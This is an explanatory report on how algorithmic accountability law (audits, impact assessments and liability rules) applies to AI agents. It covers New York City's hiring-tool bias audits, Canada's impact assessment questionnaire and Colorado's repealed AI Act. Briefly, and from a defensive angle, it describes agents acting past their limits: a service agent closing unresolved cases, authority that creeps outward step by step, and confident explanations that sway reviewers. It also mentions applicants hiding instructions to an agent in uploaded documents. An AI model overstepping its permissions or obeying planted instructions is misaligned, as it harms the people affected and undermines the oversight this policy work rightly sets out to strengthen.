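# Adapting audits, impact assessments and liability rules to AI systems that act on their own

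## How AI agents differ from the systems accountability law was written for

Algorithmic accountability law makes organisations answer for what their automated systems do to people. Legislators wrote most of it for software that scores, ranks or recommends. For example, a program rates a loan applicant or sorts CVs, and a person then decides whether to lend or hire. The law's three main tools are audits, which check a system against stated criteria; impact assessments, which set out in advance whom the system may harm; and liability rules, which determine who pays once harm has happened.

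Someone gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent chooses its own steps and acts through tools or accounts with little human intervention. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that agents also delete files, send messages and issue payments. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents that were open to the public at the end of 2025. Companies had released or substantially upgraded 24 of them within the previous two years. Audits, impact assessments and liability rules still apply to agents, but each takes for granted facts that may not hold for them.

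### Four properties that make a system more agentic

No agreed line separates agents from other software. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, therefore treat agency as a matter of degree and name four properties that increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
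- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its makers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

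Their example is compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers, searches the bibliographies and writes up the result. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. The user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, but also loses the ability to do so.

Agency in this sense differs from autonomy, the ability to run for a long time without an operator. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous but stay inside the factory and affect only the products they are making. Agency is closer to the economist's model in which a principal delegates a task to an agent without saying how to do it, and the two have different information and incentives.

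In 2023 Chan and colleagues were mostly anticipating such systems. By 2026 Staufer and colleagues used closely related properties as entry criteria for products already in use. To qualify, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program) on its own from a high-level request, choose its tools, and have permission to change things on a computer.

### Agency and responsibility

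Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. One objection is that a company that built or used a system could use the word to claim that the system, rather than the company, took the action.

They reply that agency and responsibility are separate matters. Calling a system agentic describes how it behaves and does not shift moral responsibility away from people. Employees are agents too, and courts still hold employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The analogy supports the point about responsibility, but it has two limits. An injured person can also sue the employee, whereas an AI system has no legal personality and cannot owe damages. Negligent hiring also requires carelessness, so an employer who chose and supervised the employee with care has a defense.

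Killoran and Park (2026) raise the objection again in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warning that "autonomous decision-making" becomes a defence when people treat the AI as the responsible party. Their answer, similar to that of Chan and colleagues, is that courts should ask which people made which decisions, and under what obligations.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

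Despite that ruling, a company that fails with the claim that nobody is responsible for an agent's act may still succeed by arguing that nobody was careless. Reed and colleagues also observe that regulators soften even strict-looking duties in practice. Once a regulator has published guidance, an organisation that followed it can often expect only an order to put things right, so the standard moves towards due diligence.

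### What audits, impact assessments and liability rules do

In an audit, an internal or external auditor checks a system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria. This can happen before or after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that most AI evaluation has focused on the period before deployment, although a system's real performance also depends on shifting data, how users respond and uses that emerge later.

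An impact assessment is an organisation's written forecast of whom a system may harm, with a plan to prevent that harm. Impact assessments come from environmental law. The organisation writes one before using the system and updates it afterwards, so its value depends on how much anyone can know at the start.

Chan and colleagues propose testing agentic systems in small experiments and simulations before deployment. They caution that a harm found in testing is a reason to investigate, but a clean result does not establish safety. They also suggest a threshold of agency above which the law could bar a system from sectors such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice. Finally, they point to an earlier proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", a public body that would have to approve each system before use, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

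A legal threshold for autonomy would be hard to apply to current products. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. They found that a single chat interface can range from level 1 to level 4 depending on the request, so the threshold would have to apply to modes of use or permissions rather than to whole products.

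Liability rules apply after harm occurs, though the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, liable for wrongs committed by someone acting on its behalf.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents, although it seems to suit systems that do an employee's work. An employer's liability rests on control over how the work is done as well as its result, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the user of an agent gives up control over how the work is done. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) conclude in *Operational Agency* that the doctrine fails for AI agents because control and legal status are both missing.

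In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English private law applies to new technology, issued a statement on AI harms. According to Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce's view is that strict product liability will apply mainly where AI forms part of a physical product.

That leaves many claims to be decided under negligence law, which holds a defendant liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family's lawyers would describe the risk broadly, as a scheduling system making dangerous mistakes, while the developer's lawyers would describe the exact chain of events, which nobody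 had seen before. The case may depend on which description the court adopts.

The Taskforce considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts "of the kind in question were unforeseeable", so liability depends heavily on how broadly a judge defines the kind. Abungu argues for a broad definition, reasoning that developers should bear the consequences of unpredictability because they choose designs that trade interpretability for performance. Under this proposal, US courts deciding whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care would accept as foreseeable that agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. They would examine the specific facts more closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness caused the injury. Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury. The argument is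 weaker where no similarly capable design is more predictable, although releasing an unpredictable system is still a choice.

### Five assumptions and what strains them

Foreseeability is one case of a wider problem. Reed and colleagues examined UK and EU regulation of online platforms, personal data and financial services, together with the EU AI Act. They found that all these regimes assume that organisations can assess and control the risks of the technology they buy, that humans make and carry out decisions, and that someone can explain a failure afterwards. Together, audits, impact assessments and liability rules rely on five assumptions, each of which is strained by at least one of the four properties.

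| Assumption | What depends on it | What strains it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed object | An audit result stays valid after the audit | Goal-directedness |
| A known purpose | An assessor can forecast harm from the stated use | Underspecification |
| A separable decision | An auditor or court can judge one decision by itself | Long-term planning |
| A human who acts | A person can catch a bad output before it does harm | Directness of impact |
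| Someone with both knowledge and control | Some party could have foreseen the harm and prevented it | Underspecification, together with a divided supply chain |

An auditor tests a system as it stands on a given day. An agent changes its approach when a step fails, because it could not otherwise keep pursuing its goal as conditions changed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "runtime behavioural drift" for the gradual shift in what an agent does as it accumulates interactions. Memory and feedback can cause this drift even if the underlying model stays the same, so an auditor cannot rely on an unchanged version number as evidence that the agent still behaves as it did when tested.

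The assumption that a system has a known purpose still partly holds for agents. Reed and colleagues, borrowing from work by Miehling and colleagues, distinguish goal autonomy, the power to set the goal, from solution autonomy, the power to choose the means. Only the human user has goal autonomy. The agent has solution autonomy, and may use it to recruit other AI systems or revise its plan. In one of their examples, a company tells a public relations agent to promote its business. An assessor would know the agent's purpose but almost nothing about what it will publish, where, or about whom. An agent's stated purpose can therefore be far from a description of what it does, whereas a CV-ranking program's comes close to one.

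An AI agent's long-term plans are hard to assess by examining one decision at a time. Chan and colleagues doubt that analysing a single decision can reveal the reasons behind a whole plan. They also note that small actions can add up to serious harm, and give rent-setting software as a possible example. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of agents' actions, treats the sequence as the unit of harm: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes how an agent's authority can expand gradually through steps that each look reasonable. To catch this, an auditor has to check whether the sequence is extending the system's reach or making its work harder to reconstruct and undo.

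The law's main safeguard has always been the human who acts, which has often been convenient for companies. In 2023 families of deceased patients sued the US insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm had denied care that physicians had approved. Killoran and Park report that UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. Whether or not that is true, the defence depends on there having been human reviewers. Even with older systems, reviewers were an imperfect protection, because people who see a stream of recommendations tend to start approving them without thought.

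An AI agent's actions may take effect without anyone reviewing them first. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) argues that findings about the accountability of chatbots, whose every output a person can review, do not carry over to agents that act across systems without a check at each step. None of the papers it reviewed had studied agents. Products differ widely in how much human control they provide. Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents in their index gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun, and that several business platforms let an incoming email or a database change start an agent with no person involved. Other agents ask for confirmation before they edit files, log in or pay. Whether a person reviews an action before it takes effect is therefore partly a design decision. A rule could require such checkpoints,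 although *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that an agent may act faster than anyone can review, or may explain itself so confidently that the reviewer simply agrees.

Solution autonomy directly weakens the remaining assumption, that one party has both knowledge and control, because whoever lets an agent choose its own steps knows less about what it will do and has less control over it. Reed and colleagues describe how the remaining knowledge is divided along the supply chain. The developer, which builds and trains the model, knows its limits and past failures but not what customers will do with it. Another firm, often smaller and less technically capable, adapts the model for a particular use. The organisation that uses the finished system understands the setting best but may know nothing of the flaws that others found earlier. (Reed and colleagues call the adapting firm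 the "deployer", but the EU AI Act and most legal writing use that word for the organisation that puts the system to use.) The last party in the chain is the third party, a person or organisation affected by a system they did not choose to use.

HubSpot, a business software company whose product Staufer and colleagues studied, is an example of the division. Its customers assemble their own agents from templates that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Public information does not make up for this, since the researchers found no disclosed results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in the index. Chatbots have similar supply chains, but an organisation that uses a chatbot can at least read an answer before relying on it.

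Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge about risks does not reach deployers. Companies keep it confidential, a company may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when components from different firms interact. A deployer could in theory demand the information by contract, and the UK's financial regulator already requires firms to secure disclosure and access from their outsourcing suppliers. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making promises about an agent's behaviour, because the main risk is behaviour that the supplier cannot predict either. Deployers also have a reason to avoid monitoring, since the records can be used to prove what they knew, and an organisation that monitors less can more plausibly plead ignorance.

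A third party usually has no contract with anyone in the chain, so it must generally rely on negligence and show what a particular company should have foreseen. But the evidence is spread across several companies, and each may have seen only its own part.

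## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

A job applicant is a typical third party and may never hear of the software that screens applications. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring employers to commission an independent bias audit of such software and publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city designed it for tools that score, rank or recommend applicants. If an employer hands recruiting to an AI agent instead, part of the agent's work falls outside the audit, and the audited part can look fair even when the whole process is unfair.

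### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines that phrase narrowly. It applies only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer who gives a score the same weight as other factors does not need an audit. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can therefore use identical software while only one is subject to the law.

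The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and to remote jobs attached to such an office. It covers screening at any stage of the hiring process.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not approve auditors. The employer is responsible for the audit, although a vendor usually builds and maintains the tool.

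Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and tell them which characteristics the tool will assess, but a general statement on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

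The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each missing notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost an employer much more.

### How an auditor calculates an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In a worked example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity.

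Some tools score applicants without selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, instead of the selection rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues object in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that this comparison may reveal little about who gets an interview, because employers set their own cut-offs.

US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under this law, an employer with that result could keep using the tool once it had published the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency enforces the city's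 own anti-discrimination law.

The law therefore works mainly through publicity. Applicants can avoid employers with poor audit results, and regulators or lawyers can use the results to bring a case. These risks also give employers a reason not to post poor results on their websites.

### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because the researchers drew most of it from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates.

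A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have put the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." An outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

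Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Selective publication may explain why there were so few. In interviews for a companion study, auditors reported that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found more reports, 44 in all, containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. Their collection covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall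 outside the law.

Data quality was a larger problem than the number of audits. Auditors are supposed to use records of how a tool treated real applicants, and may use "test data" only when those records are too few. DCWP set no requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports relied on it, and in one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit measured nothing about the tool. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report.

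83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. To show how much this matters, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates possible if every unidentified applicant belonged to the same group. If the tool selected *s* of *n* known applicants from the group, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

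The city's own example includes 250 unidentified people. Of the 390 Black applicants in the example, 170 were selected, and the formula gives a selection rate between 26.6% and 65.6%. If the rate for white applicants is held constant, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the published 0.84. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, and 28% could have been if the unidentified applicants resembled the identified ones.

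### How the city enforced it

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by DCWP when they published in 2025. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Nobody has ruled on whether those 17 were violations, but the difference is large given that the check mostly involves comparing a web page with a list of requirements.

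The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) waited for complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Better call routing would help only to a limited extent, since most applicants do not know which tool an employer used or whether the law covers it. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

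Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert to the law firm's clients, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and data analysis division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The rules will probably stay the same for now. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no revision of them, although the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

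### A recruiting agent under the same law

Suppose an employer tells an AI agent to fill an engineering post. The agent searches a résumé database, writes to promising people, screens those who apply, books interviews with the best and shows the employer the interview calendar.

Local Law 144 does not cover the agent's first two steps. DCWP defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, and its guidance excludes scanning a résumé bank, contacting potential candidates and inviting applications. A person the agent never contacts has no right to a notice and is not counted in any audit. The exclusion mattered less when a recruiter ran the search and software only ranked the applications, but an agent that controls the search can determine much of the outcome before anyone applies.

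Screening is easier to bring within the law. An agent that rejects applicants by itself has replaced human discretion, and an employer that accepts its choices relies on nothing else. The employer could still argue that the agent takes actions and produces no "simplified output", though a decision to reject someone implies a classification. A more practical way to avoid the law is to have a recruiter look over the shortlist and to declare that the recruiter's view counts at least as much as the agent's. Outsiders could not easily disprove this, even if the recruiter approved every name.

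Auditing the steps separately can also hide their combined effect. In the invented example below, the database holds 10,000 suitable people from each of two groups, A and B, and group B passes every step at 90% of group A's rate.

| Step | Group A: pass rate, number left | Group B: pass rate, number left | Ratio at this step | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the database | 50%, 5,000 | 45%, 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
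| Contacted, and applies | 40%, 2,000 | 36%, 1,620 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Passes screening | 50%, 1,000 | 45%, 729 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Gets an interview | 80%, 800 | 72%, 525 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Each of the four steps has a ratio of 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. Over the whole process, 8% of group A and about 5.2% of group B reach an interview, a ratio of about 0.66 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is below the 0.8 threshold. An audit under Local Law 144 would start from the people who applied. Even if it combined screening with scheduling, the ratio would be 0.81 (800 out of 2,000 compared with 525 out of 1,620), still above the threshold.

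The multiplication applies to any hiring process with several steps, including one run entirely by people. It also assumes that the same group loses out at each step, although a group might do badly in the search and well in the screening. But when an agent carries out every step, a preference it applies in the search may well recur in the screening, and there is no recruiter between the steps who might notice that the list has become oddly uniform.

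Pooled data is also less informative about an agent than about a scoring tool. One employer might tell the agent to find people who resemble the company's current engineers, and another might tell it to look beyond the usual universities. The two agents would search for different people even though the vendor's product is the same, so their combined records would not accurately describe either one.

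### Auditing the whole sequence

An audit of a recruiting agent would need to follow people from the initial search to the interview or rejection. Gerchick and colleagues already recommend examining hiring tools within the full hiring process, including their interactions with other tools and with human decision-makers. For an agent, the auditor would report the impact ratio at each step and for the whole sequence. The calculation takes very little work if the agent keeps an action log, a time-stamped record of what it did and which tools it used.

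Auditors would often lack demographic data, because people in a résumé database have usually not told the employer their sex or race, and DCWP forbids auditors to infer either. Missing data already undermines audits of applicants, and for people who never applied, nearly all of the data could be missing. The city would have to let auditors estimate sex and race, with published error ranges, or accept another kind of evidence for the early steps.

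The law is also an obstacle, though perhaps a small one. The definition that excludes people who have not applied is in DCWP's rules, while the statute's audit requirement refers only to screening "a candidate or employee". DCWP could therefore try to widen the audit without a City Council vote, although the statute limits notices to candidates who have applied, and employers might challenge the change in court.

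#### Paired test candidates

Simulation avoids missing data on sex and race because the auditor assigns these characteristics to fictional candidates. The auditor creates pairs of candidates whose résumés match in everything relevant to the job but differ in a signal of sex or race, such as a name. The agent then does its whole task in a copy of its working environment, with a mock database, mailbox and calendar. A gap in how it treats the paired candidates is good evidence that the signal caused the difference.

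Such a test needs many candidates, because few people reach the end of the process. By a standard sample-size formula, telling an interview rate of 8% from one of 5.2% takes about 1,300 simulated candidates per group, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity in the city's example, that makes about 18,000. Close matching should reduce the number. Generating résumés and running software is cheap compared with collecting as many real applications, so the main expense is likely to be building and checking a realistic environment.

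Auditing an agent would require more access than auditors usually get. According to interviews cited by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors of existing tools struggled to obtain the data they wanted. One suggested remedy is an interface that lets auditors run any test they choose without seeing the vendor's model weights. For an agent, the interface would also have to reproduce the employer's instructions, tools and permissions, since these shape the agent's behaviour as much as the model does. Local Law 144 puts no duty on vendors, so an employer could obtain such access only by contract. A large employer might be able to negotiate this, but a small one probably could not. The US case *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can itself be liable for discrimination.

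The city's experience with test data is a reason for caution, because an auditor who may invent both the candidates and the environment can make the test as easy as the client likes. DCWP would have to specify how to build the pairs or keep its own set secret from employers. Even in a good simulation, fictional candidates reply to messages according to a script, so the test can show whom the agent contacts but not whether its messages put some real people off.

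#### Samples from action logs

Records of real searches fill part of that gap. An auditor could draw a random sample of completed searches and trace what the agent looked for, whom it dropped and what it did when a step failed. The auditor might find that the agent narrowed its search to three universities after receiving too many results. With only the final selection rates, the auditor could measure the effect of that choice but would not learn its cause.

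Reading logs takes skilled labour, so a sample would have to be small, and a small sample is poor evidence about rates. Auditors could best use it to explain gaps found by other means and to check that the agent in the simulation works the same way as the one in use. The logs also contain personal details about people who never agreed to take part in recruitment, so auditors would need rules on confidentiality and deletion.

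Employers have a strong incentive not to monitor a hiring agent, since a rejected applicant's lawyer can use a full log of its rejections as evidence. A duty to keep logs would therefore have to specify what they contain and how long employers must keep them. Otherwise, employers with something to hide could comply by keeping records that reveal little.

#### A new audit after a change

Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, whether or not the tool has changed. Even this schedule has proved hard to keep. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The reports often omitted the tool's version number, so the researchers could not tell whether a different result was due to a change in the tool.

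Replacing an agent's underlying model, giving it a new tool or rewriting its instructions can each change who gets an interview. Employers could not afford a full independent audit after every change, and requiring one would discourage them from correcting faults. It would be cheaper to rerun the paired simulation automatically after any change, and to call in the auditor only when the model or tools change or when the results shift beyond a set limit. The yearly audit should remain, to catch drift in the agent's behaviour that is not linked to any recorded change.

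DCWP would have no direct way of knowing that an employer had changed an instruction. It missed most of the potential defects in 32 published audits, which are much simpler than the record of a simulation. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. For agents, the entry could include the current model, the list of tools and a digital fingerprint of the instructions, so that an inspector could detect a change without the instructions being made public. An inspector could then use the demonstrations that DCWP has promised to compare the agent in use with its entry and run it on a few dozen of the city's own test candidates. That is too few to measure a ratio of 0.9, but enough to catch an agent that differs from the one the auditor examined.

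## Impact assessments in Canada and Colorado

New York City's audits cover a hiring tool's past results, while Canada requires federal departments to write an impact assessment before they automate a decision. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required assessments from private companies as well, but repealed it in 2026 before that requirement took effect. An organisation that uses an AI agent has to write the assessment before the agent has chosen its steps.

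### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The Directive concerns administrative decisions, which are official decisions, such as granting a benefit, that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, though not to the Canada Revenue Agency, and covers simple rule-based software as well as AI. It also covers small pilots if their outputs affect real clients.

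The assessment is an online questionnaire that the department completes at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Most of these points come from questions about data (55 points) and the system's effects (52 points), and the rest come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the decision. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points and cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

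A department deducts 15% from its raw impact score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels, which determines the department's duties. The table lists the main duties in the Directive's 2023 text. The government amended the Directive in 2025, but higher levels still require more expert review and human involvement.

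| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Who may make the final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

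Some duties apply at every level, including legal advice, bias testing, monitoring and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

Suppose a department plans software that decides applications for a disability benefit, and the department's assessment answers give a raw score of 95. That is 56% of the maximum 169, which is Level III, so an official must make each final decision. The department then documents safeguards that earn 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), which qualifies the system for a 15% deduction. Its score falls to 80.75 (95 × 0.85), or 48% of the maximum, which is Level II, so the software may refuse applicants by itself. With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), the system would have stayed at Level III.

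One mitigation point can therefore determine whether a human makes the final decision when the raw score is between about 87 and 99. The department can also miss up to 15 mitigation points, possibly including those for keeping an audit trail, and still take the deduction.

### Which answers change for an agent

The department could instead give the same work to an AI agent, which would read each application, look up other records, write to applicants for missing documents and close a file when nobody replies. Some of the assessment's questions would have the same answers, such as who the clients are and why the department wants to automate, but others would be much harder to answer.

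The tool has only one question about the decision, worth at most 8 points, but the agent makes several decisions: which record to believe, how much proof to demand and when to close a file. To answer the data questions, the department must be able to list its sources, but the agent may find new ones. The impact questions cover how long the effects last and whether the department can reverse them. An official can reopen a closed file in a minute, but the applicant may have lost months of payments. The risk of exploitation also rises, because an applicant could hide instructions to the agent in an uploaded document.

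Missing information can lower an agent's score, because an assessor who does not know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. Suppose a fully informed assessor would give the agent a raw score of 105. After the deduction, that is still 53% of the maximum, so a human would have to make the final decisions. If the assessor lacks answers worth 10 points, the raw score falls to 95 and the agent reaches Level II, as the simpler software did. A department may therefore be able to give its agent more freedom because it knows less about it. The second assessment and later reviews can fill some of these gaps, but not those that depend on situations the agent has not yet encountered.

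Canada's rules better address which steps in a decision count. The Government of Canada's guide on scope includes systems that make one decision in a series, even if an officer makes the last one, and systems that only summarise a client's information for the officer who decides on eligibility. A department therefore cannot avoid the assessment by having an official make the final decision.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that departments use agents mainly for narrow internal work, with public servants authorising any consequential action. It adds two principles to existing policy. Bounded autonomy means that the department sets explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. Recoverability means that staff can pause the agent and restore a safe state, and that a log the agent cannot alter records everything it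 does. Departments should reassess the risks whenever the tools, data sources, permissions or scope change.

An example in the guide shows why an agent's permissions matter more than its purpose. A department intends a service agent only to draft replies and route cases. But some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as closed, so during a busy period the agent starts closing cases that nobody has resolved. In the guide's better version, the department has blocked the agent from changing a case's status, and any attempt to do so pauses the agent and alerts staff. The scenario is not evidence that such controls work in practice. The guide is also only advice, and it does not change how the questionnaire is scored.

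### Colorado's repealed duty to assess

Colorado's 2024 Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). It covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, health care and education. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, with the assessment repeated every year and after any substantial modification.

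Companies objected to the cost. The law firm Taft reports in *Colorado Act Legislation* that many in the technology industry expected the Act to drive companies out of Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also points to political pressure, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay parts of its own AI Act. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the Act violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the case.

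The legislature replaced the Act within two weeks. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official record of the new bill, shows that a senator introduced it on 1 May, the House passed it 57 to 6, the Senate passed it 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

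In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, criticised the new law for dropping the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC also objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to automate important decisions, and that people cannot sue under it. No company ever had to comply with the 2024 Act, so there is no experience against which to check either side's predictions about it.

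The yearly assessment would have been a useful but incomplete safeguard for agents. The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's use. Under a definition like that, an agent whose behaviour drifts through memory and feedback would not count as modified, so a deployer could wait for the next yearly assessment.

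### What replaced it

Senate Bill 26-189 shifts most of the protection to after a decision is made. A company must give notice that it uses automated technology to influence decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care or essential public services. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough. If someone then suffers an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it.

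The person may then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must examine the available primary evidence rather than simply accept the system's output. But the company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers documentation and tell them about material updates, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years.

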